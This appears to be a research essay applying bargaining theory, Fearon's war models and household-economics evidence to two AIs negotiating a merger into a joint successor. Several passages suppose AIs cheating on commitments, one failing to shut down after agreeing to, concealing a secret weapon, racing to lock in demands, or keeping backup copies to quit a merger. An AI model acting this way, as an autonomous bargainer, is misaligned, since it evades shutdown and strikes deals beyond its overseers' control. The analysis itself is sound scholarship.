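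That leaves hidden information and promises that a party would later have reason to break. Hidden information is a problem only because the parties have reason to lie about it. If North and South each felt certain of victory, each would value war at $80 and no split could satisfy both. But rational leaders would realise they could not both be right, and they could compare what they knew.

Suppose instead that they agree on the odds, but North does not know what a war would cost South. North thinks there is a 75% chance that the cost is $20, which would make war worth $30 to South, and a 25% chance that it is only $5, which would make war worth $45. North can make one final offer. If it offers just over $45, South accepts in either case and North keeps almost $55. If it offers just over $30, North has a 75% chance of keeping almost $70 and a 25% chance of a war worth $30 to it, an average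 of almost $60. North does better with the lower offer, so there is a 25% chance of war.

South cannot prevent this by announcing its costs. Even if they were high, South would say they were low to get a better offer, so North has no reason to believe the announcement. Costly actions such as mobilising troops are more convincing, because a country unwilling to fight would be less likely to take them. But many of these actions are convincing because they raise the risk of war.

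Fearon gives historical examples of both problems. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they expected Russia to bluster whether or not it would fight. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain of winning, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at one half. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army's quality.

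Hidden information makes war possible without making it certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin landed heads. In the example above, North makes the same offer in every case, and whether it leads to war depends on something North cannot see.

### Making promises stick

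A merger is most useful against broken promises. In Dai's example, a country would conquer its neighbour with probability 0.9. The two could roll a die instead of fighting, but the neighbour refuses because the stronger country could attack even after losing the roll.

Dai also considered a deal in which the neighbour surrenders at once and receives compensation for the 10% chance it gives up. This deal fails for the same reason, because once the stronger country has taken over, it can seize the compensation too.

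A joint successor could make either deal work. If it controlled both armies, it could roll the die and carry out the result, or pay the compensation from resources that neither country could touch. But the countries would first have to hand their armies over to it. Slepnev suggested that two AIs agree on a design, build the successor in a place that both can monitor, transfer their resources to it gradually, and then shut down. They would arrange each step so that any cheating helped the other side. Someone objected that one AI might fail to shut down when the other did. A merger therefore needs a way to keep both parties honest until the handover is complete, but not forever.

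### Proving a secret advantage

Hidden strength is harder to deal with because it matters before the successor exists. Suppose A and B agree to base their fallbacks on a forecast of war. As in an earlier version of the running example, B thinks A would win with probability 0.6 and that the war would leave a quarter of the resource. The fallbacks are then 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, and the Nash rule gives A 54% of the resource. But A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.8. If the forecast used 0.8, the fallbacks would be 0.4 and 0.1, and A would get 63%.

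A wants the extra 9 percentage points, but if it shows B the weapon, B may build a defence. Slepnev proposed that B commit in advance to giving A a larger share if an agreed check confirms the advantage. B could do this by letting A watch it build a successor that contains the commitment. In the example, B would promise A 63% if the weapon worked and 54% if it did not.

This improves on North and South's situation because a false claim would fail the check. If checks were easy and safe, B could also treat A's refusal as a sign that A had nothing to show.

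Critics in the discussion doubted that a safe check was possible. If A reveals only that it has an advantage, B has a reason to look for it. The advantage might be a way to cheat on commitments, and then B could not rely on anything A signed. Another critic pointed out that B may have to reveal its successor's source code to make its promise believable, and that would expose B's secrets. Both sides would then need a neutral arbiter that knew everything and controlled enough resources to stop either from cheating. Such an arbiter would be much like the merged AI, so A and B would have to merge before they could negotiate the merger.

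The last objection is too strong if the check can be narrow. A and B could build a sealed program that examines A's weapon, reports only which of the two shares applies, and then deletes itself. B would learn from the answer that A had some advantage, but by then the terms would be binding. Such a program would take less work to build than a full successor, although A and B would still have to trust it and make sure that neither could attack while it ran. They would also reward A for its weapon, which gives agents a reason to arm before they meet.

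Imperfect inspection can cause conflict even if neither side is hiding its strength. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, studies a claimant who takes part of a resource and a responder who sees only a noisy sign of how much. The responder can accept or start a conflict that leaves both with nothing. If the responder always accepted, the claimant would take too much, so the responder has to fight whenever the sign looks bad enough. It therefore sometimes fights over a claim it was willing to accept. Such fights become rarer as the sign becomes more precise. If A wrote the successor's code and B could inspect it only imperfectly, B might similarly have to reject some honest code to deter A from cheating.

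A and B can sometimes avoid a war without knowing each other's exact strength. In the example with the secret weapon, a war would destroy so much that A would accept any share above 16%, while B, unaware of the weapon, would let A have up to 96%. Hidden strength is more dangerous when a war would destroy little. If each had a secret weapon and expected to win with probability 0.8, and the war would destroy only a twentieth of the resource, each would refuse anything below 61%, so no split would satisfy both.

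### Why lasting agreements can take longer

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that better enforcement can make mergers harder to agree on, because each side has more reason to hold out for good terms when those terms will last. Without that incentive, hidden strength would be the only obstacle left, and better enforcement should make mergers easier to agree on.

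In the model, two countries must choose between two deals. Each prefers a different one, but both prefer either deal to none. In the bargaining phase, each country waits for the other to give in, and both are worse off while there is no agreement. When one gives in, the enforcement phase begins under the other's preferred deal. Either country can then gain by cheating until the other notices, after which cooperation ends for good.

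A deal holds up if both countries care enough about the future, can detect cheating quickly and would lose a lot if cooperation ended. Lopsided deals are harder to sustain, because the country with the worse terms has more reason to cheat. When the countries are choosing between two deals, they have no reason to bargain seriously if neither would hold up, but if both would, each country has reason to hold out for the one it prefers.

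How long they hold out depends on their discount rate, r, the rate at which they value future benefits less than present ones. Let d be the yearly difference between the better deal and the worse one, and let c and k be the two countries' yearly costs of having no agreement. Fearon puts the total yearly value of either deal at 1. If the dispute is not settled at once, the average delay in years is

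d / (r × (1 + c + k − d)).

Suppose the better deal is worth 1 a year, the worse one is worth 0, and having no agreement costs each country 5 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the average delay is one year, and there is a 63% chance of an agreement within that time. More patient countries wait longer:

| Discount rate | Average delay | Part of the gain lost to delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 9% |
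| 5% | 2 years | 9% |
| 1% | 10 years | 9% |

Patience lengthens the delay in two ways. It makes the better deal worth more, because the country gives more weight to future years under that deal. It also reduces the loss from waiting, because an agreement next year is nearly as good as one today. But the last column stays the same, because ten years is a small part of the future to a country that discounts it so little. The formula therefore shows that permanent terms can cause very long standoffs, but not that patient parties lose a larger share of their potential gains.

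These figures are for the most wasteful equilibrium in the model. In others, one country often gives in immediately.

Hidden strength gives the countries another reason to wait. In a second version of the model, each country loses between 1 and 2 a year while there is no agreement, and only that country knows its figure. A country that loses less can hold out longer, so waiting is a way to prove strength. At a discount rate of 10%, a country that loses 1.5 a year gives in after about four years, while one that loses 1.1 waits about 17. The talks end as soon as either country gives in, which takes about three years on average. Here too, halving the discount rate doubles the delay.

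The main weakness of the model is that it allows only two deals. Countries can usually compromise between two extremes, and in standard models with many possible deals and no secrets, the parties agree at once. When there are both many deals and secrets, theory doesn't settle how long agreement takes. In some equilibria the delay disappears as waiting becomes less harmful, while in others it grows without limit because strong parties have to wait longer to prove their strength.

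### Evidence from arms and trade talks

Fearon finds the predicted pattern in the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the 1950s, neither could easily verify what the other was building, and the Americans in particular did not negotiate seriously. Reconnaissance satellites largely solved this problem in the early 1960s. When the two sides later negotiated the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, the main difficulty was deciding which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

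Even before the satellites, verification may not have been the largest obstacle. In a 1955 memo, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production forever and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. He was prepared to bear the cost of an arms race in the hope of better terms later.

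Trade negotiators behaved similarly. In the Kennedy Round, the key concessions came just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired in 1967. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let three such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Governments had good reason to fight over the result because they expected to be bound by it.

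The evidence is suggestive, and Fearon calls the assessment preliminary. Nobody can measure a government's discount rate directly, so Fearon compares kinds of agreement by how long they usually last. Territorial disputes and civil wars, whose settlements are supposed to be permanent, often drag on for years, while governments quickly agree on short-lived measures such as propping up a currency. But territorial disputes and civil wars differ from currency problems in many other ways, and trade talks are slow partly because they are complicated and governments need support at home.

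Fearon's account also helps explain why Dai and Slepnev disagreed about whether bargaining or enforcement was the larger problem. When people cannot enforce a deal, they rarely bother to negotiate it, so anyone who studies serious negotiations will find mostly disputes over terms. Dai's examples of waste in companies and universities involve deals that people do not try to make. If AIs could enforce such deals, more of them would be worth negotiating, and more of the remaining trouble would be disputes over terms, which were Slepnev's concern.

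### When one side is growing stronger

A long future can cause conflict for a different reason if the balance of power is about to change. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested this with 72 student volunteers. Half played a game with a short expected future, and half played one with a long expected future.

In each period, player A offered player B part of a resource worth $1. If B accepted, they divided it for that period. If B refused, each paid 20 cents and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for the rest of the game. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first period and 70% afterwards. After each period, the game had a 30% chance of continuing in one version and a 70% chance in the other.

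In the long game, theory predicts that A will leave B only 24 cents per period once A is stronger. Even if A offered the whole dollar in the first period, B could expect only $1.56 in total. B can expect $2.13 by refusing immediately, while it still has a 70% chance of winning. B should therefore refuse every first offer, although fighting wastes 40 cents. In the short game, the later periods matter less, and B should accept any first offer of at least 73 cents.

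Each student played everyone else in the session once, and then everyone played again. The second time, B refused more often in the long game:

| First-period offer to B, second time through | Refused, long game | Refused, short game |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 63% | 51% |
| At least 50 cents | 61% | 45% |
| At least 70 cents | 61% | 35% |

The difference across all offers could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.08), but for offers of at least 70 cents it is large and unlikely to be accidental. The students were still far from the theoretical prediction that B would refuse every offer in the long game and accept A's offer in the short one. One reason is that A offered too little in the short game, averaging 63 cents the second time. The results moved towards the prediction as the students gained experience.

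In Fearon's 1998 model, the countries delay because they can make a lasting agreement and each wants better terms, whereas in Tingley's game, B refuses because A cannot promise to be generous later. A lasting agreement would solve B's problem. In the long game, giving B between 64 and 76 cents every period would leave both players better off than fighting. A merger could lock in such a division with fixed weights, even if A's strength later changed.

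Tingley's problem could return while A and B carry out the merger. If A hands over its resources first, it becomes weaker and B may demand new terms, so A has reason to refuse. A and B would need to transfer resources in small, matched steps, or let the successor defend the resources it already holds against both of them.

### Terms that nobody can reopen

A and B have the strongest reason to hold out when the successor's weights are permanent. The dispute over bargaining rules shows how much they could lose by doing so. When A's fallback was 0.5 and B's was 0, the equal-gain rule gave A 83% of the resource and the equal-sacrifice rule gave it 59%. Suppose A and B receive these utilities every year, consider only these two rules, and wait for each other to give in as Fearon's countries do. The average delay is then 2.7 years at a discount rate of 10% and 27 years at 1%. In both cases, they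 lose about a fifth of the gains from merging.

This loss is serious, but most of the benefit remains. A and B could also avoid much of the loss by considering divisions between 59% and 83%, since nothing about the resource limits them to those two. The danger is greatest if each has publicly committed to one rule.

Other parties can also speed up agreement. Fearon notes that France and Germany threatened to form their own free trade area when talks with Britain stalled over the Single European Act. If a third AI could merge with either A or B, the one that held out too long might be left without a partner. That would encourage agreement but weaken whichever of the two the third AI needed less.

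Making the weights temporary would lower the stakes of the first negotiation and make agreement easier, because the merger would be less complete. But A and B would have to keep some means of bargaining again later, and each would have reason to strengthen its position before the next round.

### Racing to commit first

Instead of waiting for the other to give in, an agent can try to make giving in impossible for itself. Suppose A and B can each irrevocably demand 75% of the resource before seeing what the other has done. With fallbacks of 0.3, their utilities are:

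| | B stays flexible | B commits to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.50, 0.87 |
| **A commits to 75%** | 0.87, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.30 |

A should commit if it expects B to stay flexible, and stay flexible if it expects B to commit. When neither can predict the other and both are in the same position, the only stable pattern is for each to commit with 44% probability. They then make incompatible demands about 20% of the time and lose the merger. Each has an expected utility of 0.62, compared with 0.71 if both always stayed flexible.

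Reading each other's code helps only if it happens before the commitment. DiGiovanni's example, in which two AIs each lock in a demand for 60%, depends on the AIs reading each other's code too late. A faster AI could inspect its rival, see that it had not yet committed, and commit before the rival reacted. That would avoid a clash, but the faster AI would get the better terms.

An agent may also gain by refusing to look at the other side's demands. Wolitzky quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that someone who cannot receive messages cannot be deterred by another's commitment. In Wolitzky's model of alternating offers, a party does better when the other side sees its demands clearly and when it sees the other side's demands poorly. A company with skilled lawyers and a chief executive too busy to study counteroffers can benefit from both. A and B have to inspect each other at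 some point to merge safely, but each would like to commit before inspecting its rival.

The two agents could reduce this danger by agreeing on a date to inspect each other before they discuss terms, and by having the successor's builders reject any demand that an agent locked in before that date. Early commitments would then be useless if both agents still wanted the merger enough to drop them. But if either agent had made its demand irrevocable, the rule would prevent the merger.

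## Keeping the terms settled: evidence from households

Nobody has merged two AIs, so there is no record of how long the terms of such a merger would last. The closest case that economists have measured in detail is the household. Couples pool money and make decisions together for years, and economists have estimated how much each partner's preferences count and whether this changes after the wedding. Studies of company mergers mostly examine the price, not what happens to the terms afterward.

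### Fixed and changing weights

Until the 1980s, most economists used the unitary model, which gives the household one utility function. The couple might want the same things, or, as Paul Samuelson suggested in 1956, they might combine their separate utilities by a formula that does not depend on prices or on who earns what. In Gary Becker's version, the head of the family controls the money and cares about everyone else's welfare.

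In the model, if the couple's joint goals are fixed, only their total income affects what they buy. An extra £10 a week should change their purchases in the same way whether the husband or the wife receives it. Economists call this prediction income pooling, and they can test it.

Pierre-André Chiappori's collective model, first published in 1988, keeps the partners' utility functions separate. It assumes that the couple reaches the Pareto frontier, so their choices maximise a weighted sum of the two utilities. The weights can depend on wages, prices and anything else that affects each partner's say, such as divorce law or which of them receives a benefit. Jayachandran and Voena (2025) point out in *Women's Power in the Household* that if none of these things affected the weights, the collective model would reduce to the unitary one.

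The successor that Dai proposed would be a unitary household in this sense, because its choices would not depend on which maker had contributed which assets. Couples show whether two parties with a joint objective behave this way while both still exist.

### Estimating the weights

Economists cannot observe a couple's weights, so they usually start from who consumes what. Jayachandran and Voena collected estimates from low- and middle-income countries of the woman's share of what the two adults consume. The estimates range from 38% to 55%, and more than two thirds are below half, though many have wide margins of error. Voena (2017) lists a Dutch estimate of 49% in *Household Decisions and Female Empowerment*.

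The weight implied by an agent's share of consumption depends on the agents' utility functions. Suppose A and B divide a resource and B gets 38%. If both have square-root utilities, B's weight is 0.44. If both have logarithmic utilities, under which the value of extra consumption falls faster, B's weight is 0.38. The weight therefore cannot be inferred from the shares alone, and most researchers report only the shares.

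Jayachandran and Voena also describe an experiment in China that measured influence more directly. Carlsson and colleagues asked husbands and wives to make choices with real money that revealed how patient they were, first separately and then together. The researchers treated the couple's joint patience as a weighted average of each partner's. On average, wives had 67% as much weight as their husbands, or about 0.4 against 0.6, and husbands had more influence in 99% of the couples. Because these weights apply to patience rather than utility, they don't require a common utility scale, but they cover only one kind of decision.

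Even an accurate weight can be a misleading measure of bargaining power. A husband who cares about his wife's welfare gives weight to her preferences without any bargaining, so the weight on her preferences partly reflects his affection.

### Who receives the money

In the late 1970s, Britain transferred a substantial payment for children from fathers to mothers. Fathers had mostly received it as a tax allowance in their pay, while mothers received it as child benefit in cash. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, treated this as a natural experiment because the couples had not chosen the change. They found that family spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's after the reform.

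This contradicts income pooling. Couples without children showed no similar shift, so a general change in tastes or prices is a less likely explanation. Later changes in the amount of child benefit seem to have affected mainly what parents spent on adults, so the evidence from them is less clear.

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, looked for changing weights in ordinary spending. Suppose the price of tea rises by a penny and a shopper receives just enough money to make up for it. If the shopper is a single person with consistent preferences, coffee purchases will change by the same amount as tea purchases would if the price of coffee had risen by a penny instead, with the shopper compensated in the same way.

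A couple can violate this rule, because a price change may also shift their weights. But if the couple is efficient, they can violate it only in a limited way, because the two weights add up to 1 and any shift in power is therefore a change in one number. In Canadian spending surveys, single people followed the rule and couples did not, and the couples' violations fitted the collective model.

That is better evidence against fixed weights than for efficiency, since a test can miss some kinds of waste. In Burkina Faso, households farmed women's plots less intensively than similar men's plots. They could probably have grown more by moving some labour and fertiliser from the men's plots to the women's.

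More recent experiments give less support to the idea that money brings influence. Researchers have chosen at random which households receive a cash transfer and whether the husband or the wife gets it. According to Jayachandran and Voena, the results are mixed but generally fail to reject income pooling. Many of these experiments were too small to detect a modest effect, and some husbands may take control of money meant for their wives. But random assignment is a stronger design than comparing spending before and after a reform, so these results still challenge the earlier ones.

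### Easier divorce

Divorce law affects what each partner can expect if the marriage breaks down. From around 1970, most American states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Until then, a spouse who couldn't get consent or prove fault in court could leave, but not remarry or take a share of the couple's assets.

Models of the household differ in their predictions about this reform. If a couple has one fixed set of goals, the reform should not change how the partners treat each other. The same is true if they bargain and their fallback is an unhappy marriage in which both stop cooperating. But if the fallback is divorce, the reform should help whichever partner most wants to leave, even in couples who stay together.

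*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2006) compares 36 states and the District of Columbia, which changed their laws at different times, with 14 states that did not change theirs in this period.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the reform | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide among women | 8–10% lower on average over 20 years | Could be zero if each state had its own trend |
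| Suicide among men | No clear effect | Estimate too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect |
| Husbands' violence against wives | About one third lower | Most states had reformed before the first survey |
| Women killed by their partners | About 10% lower | The fall may have begun before the reform |

The evidence on suicide among women is the most convincing. Their suicide rates showed no unusual fall before the laws changed, and the later fall was concentrated among women aged 25 to 65, the group divorce law was most likely to affect.

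The figures on violence are better evidence about bargaining, even though the surveys were poorly timed. In an average year, about 12% of couples reported that the husband had used violence. The reform seems to have lowered this by about 4 percentage points, but in the following decade it reduced the proportion of people who were married by only 1–2%. Extra divorces are therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall, and some husbands probably became less violent because their wives could now leave.

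### Do the weights change after the wedding?

None of this shows whether couples renegotiate constantly or only when one partner is ready to leave. Economists distinguish three cases. With full commitment, the couple sets the weights at marriage and never changes them. With no commitment, they bargain again whenever circumstances change. With limited commitment, they keep the existing weights until one partner would be better off leaving, then raise that partner's weight just enough to keep them from leaving.

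Suppose A and B divide the resource from the running example afresh every year and start with equal weights. A's fallback rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and then 0.8, before returning to 0.3, while B's stays at 0.3. For simplicity, both agents consider only the current year, and without commitment they apply the Nash rule each time. A's share is then:

| A's fallback | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
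| Full commitment | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Limited commitment | 50% | 50% | 64% | 64% |
| No commitment | 50% | 65% | 78% | 50% |

Under limited commitment, the first improvement in A's fallback has no effect, because half the resource already gives A a utility of 0.71. When the fallback reaches 0.8, A would rather leave than accept half, so B raises A's share to 64%. A keeps this share after its fallback drops again, because the new terms are also binding and B still does better by staying. Under Critch's rule, by contrast, the weights depend on how well each party predicts events.

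Mazzocco developed the first test for full commitment in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour* (2007). If the weights are fixed, news that arrives after the wedding should not change how a couple shares its resources. It did in American consumption data, so Mazzocco rejected full commitment. Other researchers reached the same conclusion from the effects of inheritances in the United States and a pension reform in Japan.

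Whether news shifts the weights seems to depend on its size. *Household Sharing and Commitment* (Lise and Yamada, 2014) used Japanese data on what each partner bought and how each spent their time. Wives who could earn more relative to their husbands had larger weights. When relative wages changed unexpectedly during a marriage, the weights moved in the same direction, but only about half as much, and the effect was statistically significant only for large changes, as limited commitment predicts.

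To distinguish limited commitment from no commitment, Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues (2022) looked at the effects of past events in *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply*. In the last column of the table, A's earlier success still affects its share under limited commitment, but not under no commitment. Similarly, if a past wage rise strengthened a wife's position, it should still affect the couple's working hours only under limited commitment. After accounting for income, wealth and taxes, she should work fewer hours than she otherwise would, and her husband more, because a partner with a larger weight gets more leisure.

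Theloudis and colleagues found this pattern on average among American couples over two decades, and rejected both full commitment and no commitment. But couples differed widely, and many showed no sign of bargaining after marriage, as if they had committed fully.

Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*, extended the test to almost 40,000 couples in 15 European countries. They rejected both full commitment and no commitment in 11 countries, though the evidence was weak in a few of these. In Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia and the United Kingdom they could reject neither, perhaps because the estimates were too imprecise. They did not reject limited commitment in any country, although Greece was borderline (p = 0.087).

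Failing to reject limited commitment does not prove it. If bargaining explains the results, a rise in one partner's wage should also weaken the other partner's bargaining position, but most estimates of that effect were not statistically significant. The changes in weights were also small. In most of the countries, a 10% change in a partner's wage changed that partner's working hours the following year by at most 1% through its effect on the weights. In Italy and Luxembourg, the figure was closer to 3%.

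Limited commitment could also explain why the cash experiments found so little. A transfer that does not make leaving attractive should have no effect on the weights, just as A's share did not change when its fallback rose to 0.6. But unless researchers can measure how close each partner was to leaving, the theory can fit almost any result. Limited commitment also fits the British reform less well, since child benefit alone would rarely make divorce attractive. Perhaps the money mattered there because it improved a mother's position within a marriage where both partners had stopped cooperating.

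### From couples to merged agents

Some mergers, like marriages, would leave the parties free to quit. Two governments that shared an AI could do so, as could two AIs that kept backup copies of themselves. The looser merger in the AI Futures Project story could presumably split up too. Evidence from couples suggests that the terms of such a merger would survive small changes in the parties' strength but not large ones.

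The parties would also have reason to keep their options outside the partnership attractive. Economists have explained women's membership of savings clubs as a way to keep money out of their husbands' reach, and some spouses hide income from each other. Jayachandran and Voena note that such efforts to keep control can leave the whole household worse off. These efforts resemble arming before a merger, but they are milder and continue for as long as the partnership does.

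If the parties can foresee a change in bargaining strength, they can allow for it at the start. Jayachandran and Voena describe how this could happen with divorce laws that will favour one partner. A new couple may give that partner a smaller weight at first, whereas a couple who married before anyone expected the law could not have adjusted.

Suppose A and B will divide the resource twice, and both know that A's fallback will be 0.8 the second time. A must then get 64% in the second division, which gives A a utility of 0.8 and B 0.6. They can balance this by giving A only 36% the first time, for utilities of 0.6 and 0.8. Each then has a total of 1.4, almost as much as from two equal splits. A gains nothing overall from its stronger fallback, but only because B knew about it and could insist on better terms at the start.

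These studies have no counterpart to Dai's complete merger, because spouses cannot legally give up the right to divorce. After a complete merger, neither A nor B is left to demand new terms, so the household evidence gives no reason to expect the successor's weights to change. But it does suggest that A and B should not rely on a promise to keep the weights fixed if either can still withdraw.

Couples also differ from AIs in that partners usually care about each other, which may stop them from using every advantage. Two AIs without such feelings might press for new terms as soon as their bargaining positions changed, although they might also be better than couples at binding themselves not to.

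People also cannot rewrite their own preferences before they bargain, though they can change each other's to some extent. In *The Power of Persuasion*, Kala and McKelway studied a programme that taught women to communicate better with their husbands. Among women who were keener than their husbands on the wife working, earnings rose by nearly 60% over at least a year. These women had persuaded their husbands to think better of wives having jobs, without gaining bargaining power.

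The divorce reforms are also a reason to be wary of terms that nobody can reopen. A wife who could leave had some protection against a husband who treated her badly. B would have no such protection if the successor served B's goals much worse than B had expected. A and B could design the successor to correct certain mistakes, but they would have to agree beforehand on what counted as a mistake.
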